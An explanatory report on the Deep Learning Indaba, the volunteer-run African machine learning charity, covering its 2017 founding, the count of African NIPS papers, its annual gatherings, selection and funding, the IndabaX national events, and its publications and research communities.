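# The Deep Learning Indaba: Africa's machine learning gathering and community

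## What is the Deep Learning Indaba, and why was it founded?

The Deep Learning Indaba is a volunteer-run charity that strengthens machine learning and artificial intelligence (AI) research across Africa. Each year it holds a week of teaching, research and debate in an African city. It also gives local teams grants for smaller national events called IndabaX, and runs mentoring, prizes and a publications programme through the year. The 2025 gathering in Kigali, Rwanda, drew 988 people in person, according to the charity's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026).

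A group of mostly South African researchers started the Indaba in 2017 after seeing almost no Africans at machine learning research conferences. They wanted Africans to help make the technology as well as use it, and the Deep Learning Indaba's *About Us* page still describes the goal as Africans being "active shapers and owners" of advances in AI. The Indaba's legal body is a non-profit company in England and Wales. It registered as a charity there on 18 September 2023, six years after the first event, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance DEEP LEARNING INDABA LIMITED* entry.

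### The name and the technical terms

*Indaba* is a Zulu word for a gathering. People across southern Africa hold such meetings to share community news, discuss common problems, and advise and coach one another. Similar gatherings are called *imbizo* in Xhosa, *lekgotla* in Sesotho and *baraza* in Kiswahili. The founders meant the name fairly literally, as they planned to teach but also hoped to hear from participants what stood in the way of African research.

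Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Deep learning does this with neural networks of many layers. Ballim and Breckenridge (2018) explain how this works in *Divinatory Computation*, a paper on what AI might mean for Africa. The network turns an input, such as a photograph of a leaf, into columns of numbers. It multiplies these by adjustable weights, layer after layer, to produce a result, such as the probability that the leaf is diseased. During training the right answer is already known, so the software can measure the error in the output, work backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. By 2017 this method was behind recent advances in speech synthesis, translation and object recognition, according to Wits University's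 *Wits to host first Deep Learning Indaba in Africa*.

Machine learning researchers publish their best work at conferences more than in journals. Reviewers read the full papers, and the leading conferences reject most of them. Two of the most prestigious are part of the Indaba's founding story, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018).

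### How the first event came about

The Deep Learning Indaba grew out of a wish to bring ICML to South Africa. Stephan Gouws and Ulrich Paquet, two of the founders, gave largely matching accounts of this in interviews that Engelbrecht (2017) published in *The Deep Learning Indaba Report* within about three months of the event. Gouws remembered the idea as a question that South Africans in the field "whispered" among themselves, and Paquet called it a dream that had been around for a while.

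At the end of 2016, Paquet and Shakir Mohamed met at NIPS and decided to organise something the following year. Paquet met Benjamin Rosman by email in January or February 2017, and within a day they were discussing what to do. Serious planning began in February, and that month Mohamed asked Demis Hassabis, the head of the London AI company DeepMind, for money. Hassabis was "incredibly supportive", in Paquet's words, and the project got started. Gouws proposed the name.

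By then the group had dropped the idea of a large conference. Paquet objected that people "parachute in and out" of such events without investing in education. Gouws similarly argued that specialists fly in, discuss the state of the art with one another and fly home, while the local community gains little. A summer school with lectures and practical classes seemed more likely to have a lasting benefit. The founders still wanted the livelier parts of NIPS, so they also planned poster sessions, debates and parties.

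The organisers first planned a small event, which Paquet recalled as master classes for 40 students. An early announcement by the Deep Learning Indaba (2017) offered classes "for South African researchers and technologists" and full support for 50 students, with Africans elsewhere as a secondary audience. More than 700 people applied. The organisers took the largest lecture hall they could find, which held 300. The first Indaba ran from 10 to 15 September 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, with almost 300 participants. The Indaba was not yet a legal entity, so Wits ran the accounts, handled contracts and insurance, and waived its administration fees.

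Eight people organised that first event, and Mohamed (2017), in *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, the group's own report on it, listed them with their employers:

| Organiser | Employer in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Shakir Mohamed | DeepMind |
| Ulrich Paquet | DeepMind |
| Stephan Gouws | Google |
| Vukosi Marivate | Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR); visiting researcher at Wits |
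| Nyalleng Moorosi | CSIR |
| Benjamin Rosman | CSIR; senior lecturer at Wits |
| Richard Klein | Wits |
| Willie Brink | Stellenbosch University |

Five of the eight worked at South African research institutions, and three worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. The advisory board had a similar mix, with members from Stellenbosch, the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, IBM's African research arm, DeepMind and Brown University in the United States. The backers were also a mix of South African institutions and technology companies. In its announcement, the CSIR, South Africa's state research council, listed the partners as itself, the national Department of Science and Technology, Wits, Google and DeepMind.

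The founders knew one another partly through their studies. OneZero's *Africa is building an AI industry that doesn't look like Silicon Valley* (2019) described them as former Wits classmates and a few close colleagues, which is roughly right. Mohamed and Marivate earned engineering degrees at Wits, but Paquet studied at Pretoria and Gouws at Stellenbosch. Mohamed and Paquet took doctorates at Cambridge and later worked together at DeepMind. According to iAfrica, the idea for the Indaba came from the founders' experience of being among the only Africans at international AI conferences.

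Marivate was frustrated by what he found when he returned to South Africa after a doctorate in the United States. Students there were as able and interested as his American classmates, but had little research to join. He said in *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent* that large technology companies typically placed "sales and business offices" in Africa and did their research elsewhere. Wits University later reported that Rosman objected to a related assumption, that Africans can contribute to AI only by building applications or supplying data. The group included people who had emigrated and people who had stayed or returned, and each side had resources the other needed. The emigrants had access to the leading laboratories and their money. The researchers at home had lecture halls, students and a database of African academics that the CSIR maintained and the organisers used to find applicants.

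The founders acknowledged a drawback of that arrangement at the time. DeepMind was the largest sponsor of the first event, and many of the foreign speakers came from technology companies. Mohamed warned that participants might conclude they had to leave the continent to have a career that mattered. Three of the eight founders are still legally in charge of the organisation. The Charity Commission's *Trustees DEEP LEARNING INDABA LIMITED* entry lists Mohamed as chair and Paquet and Marivate as trustees.

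### The count of NIPS papers

The founders' best-known argument was that none of the papers NIPS accepted in 2016 had an author at a research institution in Africa. The same was true of the previous ten years. The 2016 papers had more than 150 authors from the United Kingdom and more than 1,000 from American institutions. In the blog post that first carried the result, the organisers wrote that "two entire continents" were missing from machine learning. In their November report, they described only Africa as missing, and "the missing continent" became a catchphrase in the community.

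India and China were the hopeful examples in the argument. Indian institutions also had no accepted paper at NIPS in 2006, yet by the time of the count they supplied about 20 authors a year on average. China's presence had grown in the same way, but faster. Mohamed concluded that change is achievable and that Africans could learn from both countries' strategies. The first conclusion is fair, since a country can go from no accepted papers to a steady presence within a decade. The report gives much less support for the second, because it does not identify what either country did to bring about the change. The only strategy it describes at any length is China's national AI plan, which dates from July 2017, after the rise it would have to explain.

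Mohamed himself listed the count's main weaknesses. It covered only one conference, and it included only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether African researchers were rejected or never submitted. It also missed Africans who worked outside the continent, so any paper by the founders Mohamed or Paquet at DeepMind counted for Britain. The data had a smaller problem. NIPS supplied the list of papers and countries, and Marivate explained in a technical note, vima.co.za's *NIPS Authors 2006* (2017), that the country names were inconsistent and that the organisers had to check some against the papers. The country listed was usually that of the author's institution, but in a few cases NIPS had recorded the author's own country.

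Looking at only one conference leaves out African work published at others. The report's first example of good African work is a system that detects disease in cassava plants from pictures taken with cheap phones, and the paper it cites for this appeared at a different AI conference, AAAI, in 2011. Paquet also told Engelbrecht that home-grown South African papers first reached ICML and another specialist conference, UAI, in 2017. That was the year of the first Indaba, too early for the Indaba to have caused this.

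South African researchers also had a financial reason to stay away from NIPS. Their institutions rewarded journal articles over conference papers. The state split its subsidy for a paper among the universities whose staff had written it, so each earned less from a joint paper, and the CSIR divided the credit by the number of authors when it considered promotions. A researcher who followed these incentives would publish alone, or with colleagues at the same institution, in a journal that few people in machine learning read. These incentives partly explain the zero, but they can hardly be the whole explanation, because Mohamed described only South African rules and the count covered all of Africa. He also named shortages of skills, funding, infrastructure and confidence among researchers.

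The count is good evidence that African institutions had no visible place at the field's leading conference, but poor evidence about how much machine learning Africans were doing. The founders did not really claim that they were doing little. Two months before the event, Shakir Mohamed's blog post *Strengthening African Machine Learning* (2017) described African work in the field as "strong and varied", and the later report described its isolation in separate pockets as a problem. The Indaba volunteer Albert Kahira went further in *The Missing Continent* (2024), writing that the continent "was never missing, we were just looking in the wrong place".

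### What existed already

Several African events taught machine learning or related subjects before 2017. The Indaba's organisers considered Data Science Africa the closest in spirit. It combined a three-day summer school with two days of workshops and had worked mainly in East Africa. MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa* dates its beginning to 2013, while Mohamed's report counted 2017 as its third year. The annual symposium of the Pattern Recognition Association of South Africa, held jointly with a robotics conference, had already reached its 28th year.

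Other courses served particular groups. The team behind the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, ran a ten-day summer school in data science for young graduates. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences held a data science workshop that covered some of the same topics as the Indaba, but it was much smaller and open only to South African students. A three-week school in computational neuroscience, the Neuroscience Imbizo, had also started. Companies had begun to arrive too. IBM opened a research laboratory in Nairobi in late 2013 and a second in Johannesburg in 2016.

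The Indaba's founders drew on these events. They advertised at Data Science Africa's 2017 workshops in Arusha, Tanzania, and met future participants there. The Indaba was larger, combined the lectures of a summer school with the posters, recruiters and social life of a big conference, and was open to students in any African country. Mohamed called it unique among events on the continent, which seems defensible for the combination, although few of the parts were new.

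### The two aims and the idea of ownership

One of the founders' two aims was for Africans to participate in advances in AI and machine learning. Mohamed argued that the developed world had built most of the current technology, that Africans were "receivers" of it, and that people who only receive a technology are badly placed to apply it to their own societies' problems. He also noted that the American, British and Chinese governments had all published AI strategies or major reports within about a year, and he could not tell whether any African government had considered AI in comparable detail.

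The Indaba concentrated on students because of this aim. In the application forms, most students rated themselves confident in two of the basic skills behind machine learning, so the organisers did not see schooling as the main obstacle. But while many applicants were taking master's degrees, fewer were taking doctorates, and fewer still held postdoctoral research posts. Students who stopped at a master's degree would not go on to supervise the next generation. The organisers acknowledged that they could not tell from their figures why people stopped. They hoped that a week among working researchers would show students what a research career involves and that they could have one at home.

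The other aim was to improve diversity in AI, particularly the inclusion of women and black people. The founders argued that badly designed systems cause harm, citing a tool for predicting reoffending that was biased against black people and image-trained systems that had picked up sexist associations. They reasoned that more diverse teams would be more likely to notice such faults while designing a system, and that African researchers had a special part to play. The examples show that biased systems existed, but the report does not test whether more diverse teams would have caught the faults. The founders were also motivated by the racial divisions that South African universities had inherited, a reason that hardly depended on the argument about biased software.

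A phrase about ownership joined the two aims. In July 2017 Mohamed wrote that Africans must be "contributors, shapers and owners" of the coming advances; by November the order had become "owners, shapers and contributors". None of the three words was defined, but the surrounding text makes it fairly clear that owning AI mostly meant understanding it well enough to build it and teach it to others. The report turns next to the technical skills Africans need, and soon afterwards to students and teaching. At the close of the first Indaba, the organisers asked everyone to go home and teach what they had learnt in their universities, laboratories and offices, which the report describes as the way participants "will take ownership of the field".

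The founders' idea of ownership had little to do with property. The following July, Ballim and Breckenridge asked whether the dominance of a few American and Chinese firms would bring Africa a new era of dependency, with its people supplying data and others taking the profit. A continent could train thousands of excellent researchers and still face that problem if the data, computers and companies belonged to someone else. The founders' wording could also cover this broader sense of ownership, and participants in later Indabas have argued over it.

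## What happens at the annual gathering, who attends and who pays?

The annual gathering usually takes place on a university campus, and by 2023 it had been to southern, eastern, northern and western Africa. In the Deep Learning Indaba's *Yebetumi* (2024), the report on the Accra gathering, the organisers present this circuit as a way for the whole community to own the event. Lagos was the eighth gathering by the count in Brand Times' *Deep Learning Indaba 2026*, which matches this list:

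| Year | City | Host | Attendance | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Johannesburg | University of the Witwatersrand | almost 300 | 22 |
| 2018 | Stellenbosch | Stellenbosch University | more than 500 | 30 or 35 |
| 2019 | Nairobi | Kenyatta University | 700 planned | – |
| 2020–21 | no gathering | | | |
| 2022 | Tunis | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Accra | University of Ghana | just under 800 | 36 |
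| 2024 | Dakar | Amadou Mahtar Mbow University | 617 | 37 |
| 2025 | Kigali | University of Rwanda | 988 | 43 or 47 |
| 2026 | Lagos | Pan-Atlantic University | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The attendance figures are the Indaba's own and are approximate. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana* (2026), which covers Kigali, gives 988 people in one place, 1,000 in another and "900+" in a third. Other figures in circulation are over 700 for Dakar and about 1,300 accepted for Kigali. The Kigali figure could be higher because some people who win a place never travel. Growth has been uneven. Accra was the largest gathering up to that point, Dakar was about a fifth smaller, and Kigali was 60% larger than Dakar.

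### The week's programme

The first Indaba largely followed the founders' plan for a summer school with some features of a conference. Mohamed described five days of lectures, from the foundations to current research. Each major topic had a practical class in which participants wrote and ran their own code. Sponsors had stands where they could recruit. Participants found the practicals hard, so in 2018 the organisers offered an easier track and a more advanced one. *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019) reports that the last day of the 2018 event also had parallel sessions on theory, applications and industry.

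By 2023 the programme consisted mainly of tutorials, keynote talks, a two-day research showcase and workshops. The tutorials have kept up with the field. Those in Dakar covered large language models (the systems behind chatbots), AI for biology, and federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices. One participant told the organisers that they might use parts of the federated learning practical in their own class, as the founders had hoped people would. The Indaba puts the code online. In 2025 it also ran nine online sessions after the event, and more than 150 people attended.

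Anyone can propose a workshop. The organisers chose 12 of 42 proposals for Kigali, on subjects including African languages, climate, health, robotics, finance and quantum machine learning. Some earlier workshops have grown into permanent research communities.

At the poster sessions, researchers stand beside a printed summary of their work and answer questions. The 157 posters in 2017 covered subjects from malaria diagnosis and water shortages to the structure of large prime numbers. The invited speakers judged them, and 37 students won prizes, including two trips to NIPS. According to the Kigali report, the number of posters rose from 150 in 2024 to 277 in 2025. But the Deep Learning Indaba's own report on Dakar lists 248 submissions in 2024, and the Accra report gives almost 300 for 2023. The 150 may include only the posters that were presented. If so, it isn't comparable with the other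 figures, and the poster sessions may have grown little since 2023.

Hackathons are short contests to build a working system. In Dakar, 220 people from 30 countries took part in 72-hour challenges. Meta's challenge was on machine translation for African languages with little digital text, and used data from the group GhanaNLP. The AI company InstaDeep set one on snake venom and antivenom, because snakebite is a serious public health problem in Senegal. In Kigali, 54 teams entered a contest to measure the biomass of African forests from space. Respondents to the Kigali survey rated the hackathons the most interesting and relevant part of the programme.

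The ideathon, which began in 2022, gives teams longer to develop a proposed research project or product with a mentor before pitching it to judges. It drew 54 proposals in 2025, up from 29 the year before. The organisers wanted more research ideas, but 43 of the proposals were for practical applications. The judges chose four winners, including AuthMed, a phone app that checks medicine packaging for signs of counterfeiting. An earlier winner, Amathambo AI, became a company whose software draws up rosters for doctors in South African public hospitals.

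The Accra gathering improved access for French speakers, who could apply in French, attend parallel sessions in French and listen to live translation of the main talks. About a quarter of the participants in Dakar were more comfortable in French than in English.

The Kigali organisers thought the keynotes were strong, but some had smaller audiences than expected, which they blamed on too many parallel activities. Spreading the event over six days may also have led people to skip sessions. The organisers thought the poster sessions, which had caused trouble before, needed a fundamental redesign. The food was generally good, but the queues were long, portions ran short at busy times and drinking water was hard to find. The dormitories were cleaner and the sessions ran more punctually than in earlier years.

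### Mentorship and awards

Participants regularly asked for mentoring, but after the second Indaba, Mohamed and colleagues called a sustainable long-term programme "elusive". The Indaba started a mentoring programme in 2020. It matches applicants with volunteers from a pool of more than 400 mentors, half of whom work in industry. By the end of 2024, 955 people had signed up and the mentors had completed 649 sessions. In 2025 the programme made 135 pairs, including 54 for ideathon teams and 20 for authors preparing papers, with the rest for people who had asked for career or research advice.

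Participants can also get mentoring during the week. In Kigali, about 130 people signed up each day for breakfast with senior researchers. In Dakar, Google DeepMind staff held around 20 mock job interviews, some in French. The programme for Lagos included a session in which returning participants advised newcomers. In the Kigali survey, many people credited mentoring with helping them find a thesis supervisor, publish a paper or start a collaboration. This is encouraging, but it comes from participants who chose to answer, and there is no comparison with similar people who had no mentor.

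The Indaba's four main awards honour African scholars and activists. The Kambule and Maathai awards came first, in 2018. Candidates need a nomination and letters of reference, and the selection also involves external review.

| Award | Purpose | 2025 winner |
|---|---|---|
| Thamsanqa Kambule, after a South African mathematician | Doctoral theses at African universities | Lexy Andati, for a study of the magnetic field of a radio galaxy |
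| Grace Alele-Williams, after a Nigerian mathematician | Master's dissertations at African universities | Cynthia Amol, for detecting political misinformation in mixed Swahili and English |
| Cheikh Anta Diop, after a Senegalese scientist and historian | Research, teaching and service by early and mid-career academics in Africa | Jordan Masakuna, for teaching and work on robotics, medical AI and anomaly detection |
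| Wangari Maathai, after a Kenyan environmentalist | Work by African innovators with a practical impact | Yousri Kessentini, for tools that restore and transcribe damaged handwritten documents |

### How people get a place

Selection was fairly informal in 2017. Applicants rated their own skill in calculus, linear algebra and programming, and wrote a statement about what they hoped to gain. Three organisers ranked them on the ratings and the statement. They tried not to look at CVs or ask for references, which they considered biased and often uninformative. They sorted applications into clear acceptances, clear rejections and borderline cases, then filled the remaining places from the borderline group. Postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students had priority over master's students, who had priority over undergraduates. The organisers capped participants from industry at 70.

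This process made women a larger share of attendees than of applicants, but Mohamed acknowledged that it had not done enough for racial balance. Some applicants also could not have known how much their statements would count.

The 2018 organisers used a points system to choose who attended. At least two reviewers scored each application without seeing the person's name, country or institution. Applicants earned points for technical depth, a strong reason to attend and experience of teaching others. The organisers then took the highest scorers in each group until they had filled rough quotas. About 60% of places were for people from southern Africa, the host region, and 40% for everyone else. Doctoral and master's students were each allotted 30%, people from industry 15%, academics and postdocs 10%, and undergraduates 5%. These shares add up to only 90%, so the published rule is incomplete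 or contains a mistake.

Besides admitting applicants by score, the organisers set aside 150 places for academics and industry staff who could pay their own costs, and gave one place to each of the 13 national IndabaX events. They also committed to funding at least two people from every African country. In 2023 each application still received two independent reviews, now through Baobab, the Indaba's own open-source application system. Each IndabaX country had two representatives that year.

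| Year | Applications | Attendees per 100 applications | Travel grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | almost 750 | 40 | 70 |
| 2018 | 1,298 | 44 (accepted) | 114 |
| 2023 | 2,268 | 35 | just over 200 |
| 2024 | 2,775 | 22 | 200 |
| 2025 | 2,974 | 33 | 390 |

Dakar had one attendee for every four and a half applicants, and Kigali had one for every three. Applications rose by only 7% from Dakar to Kigali, while attendance rose by 60%. The attendance figures include people who did not apply, such as speakers, organisers and sponsors' staff, so an ordinary applicant's chances of getting in were probably lower than the table suggests.

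The 390 travel grants in Kigali would cover about two-fifths of attendees. Participants with a grant may still need a visa, and the Indaba can do little about that except choose host countries with simpler rules or a helpful government. One participant in 2018 complained about the money Africans had to spend on visas for South Africa.

The Indaba sells no general tickets because demand far exceeds the number of places, according to its *General Information* page. For the Lagos gathering, one way to get a place was a lottery, according to *Participate in The Indaba*. People who could not afford the fee, travel or accommodation could apply through a separate competitive route, open to students, academics, policymakers and industry staff. Those accepted paid no registration fee but were not guaranteed a travel grant.

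Women's share of attendance has risen since the early years, from 26% in 2017 (by the first report's count) and 28% in 2018 to 45% in 2023. The Kigali report describes a fall from 50% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, but it also gives 43.6% for 2025, and the Dakar report had put the 2024 figure at 40%, so there may have been no fall. The Kigali report also describes students as the majority in Kigali, but it lists 122 undergraduates, 138 master's students and 98 doctoral researchers, a total of 358, or just over a third of the 988 participants. Either the breakdown leaves people out or students were only the largest group. The most participants came from Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda.

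### Who runs it, and who pays

Volunteers organise the Indaba. The team had eight organisers in 2017, around 50 people on the core committees in 2023, and 67 organisers in 2025. Three general chairs lead each year's team, and committees handle matters such as applications, travel, sponsorship and safety. According to the Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Organisers* page, the chairs for Lagos came from Thakaa, the drug company AstraZeneca and the non-profit Data Science Nigeria. Mohamed and colleagues warned in 2019 that the growing load on volunteers threatened the Indaba's success, but recruitment seems healthy, as more than 300 people offered to help after Kigali.

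A board of trustees is legally responsible for the charity (registered number 1204771). The company behind it dates from March 2019. The Charity Commission's entry for *Deep Learning Indaba Limited* lists the three founders already mentioned and Kathleen Siminyu as trustees. The Kigali report also names Emily Muller and Bruno Ssekiwere. Charities have to update the register themselves, so its list may be out of date.

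The first Indaba had a budget of 1.59 million rand, about $118,000, and 72% of it went to events and catering. The organisers could not pay for speakers' travel, so the speakers found the money elsewhere. Most students who received travel support were South African. In 2018 sponsors gave about $325,000, and registration fees brought in another 750,000 rand. In 2019 the press reported a budget of roughly $300,000. Student support and travel had by then become the largest item, at 44% of the budget. Flights and accommodation were still a large part of the cost in 2023, because people travel to the gathering from all over Africa.

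The charity's filed figures are much larger:

| Year ending 31 March | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £814,170 | £689,070 |
| 2025 | £902,312 | £894,009 |

The second year includes the Dakar gathering, which had roughly twice as many people as the first Indaba. Spending that year was about ten times the first Indaba's £90,000 budget, but it also covered the Indaba's other programmes, including £170,700 in grants to institutions. By then the Indaba was also distributing other funders' money. In 2024 it gave projects on African languages about $500,000 from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets.

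The Indaba has little money in reserve. At the end of March 2025, its assets exceeded its liabilities by about £151,000, or roughly two months' spending. This makes it hard to pay the early deposits that venues require, because the Indaba raises most of its money a year at a time. The trustees have been asking donors for multi-year commitments.

The 2025 donors included the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, the Mastercard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google, Google DeepMind, Apple, Microsoft, IBM and InstaDeep. Rwandan government bodies also contributed. Another donor was AI4D, a five-year partnership between Canada's development research agency (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry (IDRC, *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence development partnerships*, 2025).

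No single donor provides as much as 15% of the annual budget, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's report on the Kigali gathering. More than seven donors have given for over four years, and together they supply more than half. The funding is more varied than in 2017, when DeepMind was the largest sponsor. But the report does not name the largest donor or give individual amounts. It also lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, although they belong to the same company, so their combined share could be above 15%. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* lists the two together as sponsors of the Lagos gathering.

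## How do IndabaX events work, and has the Indaba built research capacity?

IndabaX, the Indaba's programme of national events run by local teams, began in 2018 as an experiment, with 13 events in two weeks of April. The organisers hoped that holding a smaller version in each country would reach people who could never get a place at the annual gathering.

### How a local team gets and uses a grant

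Teams apply to host an IndabaX through an online form in English, French, Arabic or Swahili. The Deep Learning Indaba's *IndabaX2024 Call for Hosts* (2023) required a draft schedule, likely speakers, expected attendance and a plan for reaching people outside the team's own institution, from first-year undergraduates to local businesses. Teams also had to explain how they would bring in more women, with a goal of at least 35% of participants. Those seeking funding added a budget and named any other sponsors, and previous hosts described what they had learnt.

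The Indaba leaves the format to the team. An IndabaX can be a day of talks, a series of tutorials, a hackathon or a group of people watching online lectures together, and ten participants are enough. The venue should normally be a university, partly because a registered institution can receive an international bank transfer more easily than an informal group can. Every event must make time for a discussion of how to spread machine learning skills further. Afterwards the team sends the Indaba a summary of that discussion, along with a report, photographs and receipts. Besides money, the Indaba offers publicity, its software for handling applications and monthly calls with other organisers.

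A small event in Tanzania shows how an IndabaX can bring people to the annual gathering. In March 2019, people from the Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology who had attended the Stellenbosch gathering ran a "mini IndabaX" on the basics of the field. They wanted more Tanzanians to apply for that year's gathering in Nairobi, according to *Mini IndabaX at NM-AIST* (2019). One speaker was Nyalleng Moorosi, an Indaba founder who by then worked at Google's AI laboratory in Accra. In *Deep Learning Indaba 2019* (2019), an attendee from the same institution reported seeing more Tanzanians in Nairobi that August. Another person, quoted in the Deep Learning Indaba's report on Dakar, first met the Indaba at the mini event, then helped to organise later ones and represented IndabaX Tanzania at the 2023 gathering. These are individual recollections, but they fit the programme's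 intended design.

### How far the programme has spread

| Year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 13 |
| 2019 | 27 |
| 2021 | 23 or 24 |
| 2022 | 25 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 47 selected |
| 2025 | 47 selected |

IndabaX already covered half the continent in 2019. In *IndabaX 2019*, Shakir Mohamed (2019) expected between 50 and somewhat more than 300 people at each event and offered grants of up to $2,000. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* lists 44 events for 2025, after three of the 47 did not take place for organisational or financial reasons. It reports a total attendance of 6,000 and an average grant of $2,000. That is an average of about 136 people per event and about $88,000 in grants, or $15 per participant, which is cheap for a programme that reaches most of the continent. But the average grant in 2025 was no higher than the maximum in 2019, and the organisers have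 called raising it their main challenge in the programme.

The 2025 totals may be partly carried over from 2024. The Dakar report also lists 47 countries selected and three events not held, and it shares several highlights with the 2025 report, including a hackathon in Burkina Faso with equal numbers of men and women in the final. Four countries joined in 2025, so the total could have stayed at 47 only if four others had left. The 2024 figures are also inconsistent. The country-by-country list for that year shows six events cancelled or postponed, rather than three, which leaves 41 events with a combined estimated attendance of about 7,600. The Deep Learning Indaba's page *Empowering Africa's AI Future* gives "at most 40 countries" for 2024.

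The programme has grown a great deal even by the lowest of these figures, and the events seem to last. Of the 27 countries on the 2019 list, 25 held an IndabaX in 2024. The exceptions were Egypt and Sudan, where the organisers cited political tensions and organisational problems. The same teams may not have carried on, and they may not have held an event every year, but this overlap is better evidence of lasting local activity than the total number of countries.

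Some of that activity existed before the grants. In Uganda, six groups came together to create the 2018 event. By contrast, Mohamed credited the first IndabaX events with creating strong machine learning communities in Sudan and Swaziland (now Eswatini), where he said there had been none.

### IndabaX in Nigeria and Chad

IndabaX Nigeria has become a small research conference. About 200 people attended in 2024. For May 2026, the organisers planned a week-long event, at the University of Ibadan and online, on AI that works with limited computing power, data and electricity. In their *Call for Papers*, they urged researchers to stop thinking that "bigger is better". There were five workshops, on efficient models, languages with little data, training across separate devices, social and cultural uses, and running AI systems after launch. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names.

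IndabaX Nigeria 2026 received 176 submissions and accepted 32, or 18.2% (Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo, 2026, *Preface*). The papers appeared in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), an open-access series that archives peer-reviewed conference papers. *Proceedings of IndabaX Nigeria 2026* (Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo, 2026) lists work on phishing emails in Nigerian Pidgin, groundwater contamination in Ibadan and medical triage in Lingala, a Central African language. One team worked on recognising cassava leaf disease with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory and computing power.

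The low acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, since it depends on what people submit. NeurIPS accepted a larger share of its submissions in 2025, about 25% (NeurIPS, 2025), but that doesn't mean its standards were lower. Six of the 32 Nigerian papers also have one of the three editors among their authors. Not all of the work is about Africa, and one paper presents a dataset for Bangla, a South Asian language. The organising is stronger evidence of capacity, because a national team attracted nearly twice as many papers as the annual gathering had the year before, arranged reviews of them and got the results into an international archive.

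IndabaX Chad is at an earlier stage. About 150 people attended its event at the University of N'Djamena in October 2024. Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou, who has run two editions, also founded the Chad AI Network, which has more than 200 members. It is unclear whether the network grew out of IndabaX or the other way round. Abounounou was runner-up for one of the Indaba's 2026 awards for his work on the first language tools for Chad's indigenous languages. According to the award citations, published below Chasi's (2026) essay *The Tensions of Pursuing African Excellence in Innovation*, existing digital tools cover only two of the country's 123 languages. His project has collected more than 68,000 transcribed audio clips and 72,000 aligned texts across 16 dialects of the Sara language family.

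### The Indaba's own publications

The founders used conference papers to show that Africa was missing from the field, so papers are a reasonable way to measure change. The Indaba received 80 submissions for its publications track in 2023. In 2024 it selected 48 papers for review, and some went on to a special volume of the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI). The organisers give the number of submissions for 2025 as 93, 95 and 96 in different parts of the same report, so submissions rose by about a fifth in two years.

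In 2025, the Indaba produced its first full peer-reviewed proceedings, in PMLR. It recruited 87 reviewers, trained them through its mentoring programme and gave them feedback on their reviews. They accepted 19 papers, a fifth of the submissions. According to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Call for Papers*, one author of each accepted paper could attend without a fee and stay in a shared dormitory but had to find the money for travel. For 2026, AI4D's *Call for Papers* said that accepted papers would go into another special IJCAI volume and that each needed at least one African author based in Africa. This rule is close to the founders' original measure, which was having an author at an African institution.

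The paper that won the 2025 best paper award would have passed it easily. Five of its seven authors listed African institutions as their employers, three of them in Ethiopia, and the other two worked in London and Hamburg. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) counted the African languages supported by 20 AI models: six large language models, eight smaller general models and six models made for African languages. It drew each model's list of languages from official documentation, technical reports and published papers.

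Hussen and colleagues found support for 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had support in every one of the smaller multilingual models. They also compared the models' coverage with Africa's share of the world's languages, about 29%. Six of the 104 languages in mBERT, a widely used model, are African, while a proportional share would be about 30. Among the general models, NLLB-200, a translation system, came closest to a proportional share, with 38 African languages out of 200. The models covered only three of the 23 writing systems in active use in Africa.

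The figure of 42 counts documented support, mostly in smaller and older systems, because the developers of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, PaLM 2 and DeepSeek do not clearly document which languages those models support. All 20 models date from before 2025, so current chatbots may well handle more. Testing the models would show more reliably which languages they can handle. *AfroBench*, by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, presents a test of language models that covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks.

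The winning paper's preprint also reverses a well-known rule about training. It gives the best number of parameters as 20 times the amount of training data, when the rule is about 20 units of text for each parameter. The archived version, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026), changes the count of languages to 41. Neither point much affects the paper's broad conclusion. A survey of other people's documentation is useful, and a team without large computers can do one, but one prize-winning survey is little evidence that the 19 papers would succeed at NeurIPS.

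### Communities that began as workshops

The Indaba has probably had more influence through research communities than through its own proceedings. It says four of these communities began at workshops during the annual gathering: Masakhane for African languages, SisonkeBiotik for health, Ro'ya for computer vision and AfriClimate AI for climate. The organisers say the workshops bring together people who work on the same subject in different countries, and that some of them keep working together afterwards. A computer vision summer school and a robotics workshop have also since held independent events.

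This history comes from the Indaba itself, and AfriClimate AI's origins are a little unclear. The Dakar report lists the group among those the Indaba welcomed for the first time in 2024 and describes that year's climate workshop as new. The group may have formed around the previous gathering, or it may have already existed and brought the workshop with it.

Masakhane is a pan-African research community that works on language technology for African languages. One early result was MasakhaNER (2021), for which Adelani and colleagues created training and test data in ten African languages. The data is for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Other researchers can use a dataset like this to train and compare their own systems, and in 2025 Hussen and colleagues cited it as an example of a benchmark for African languages.

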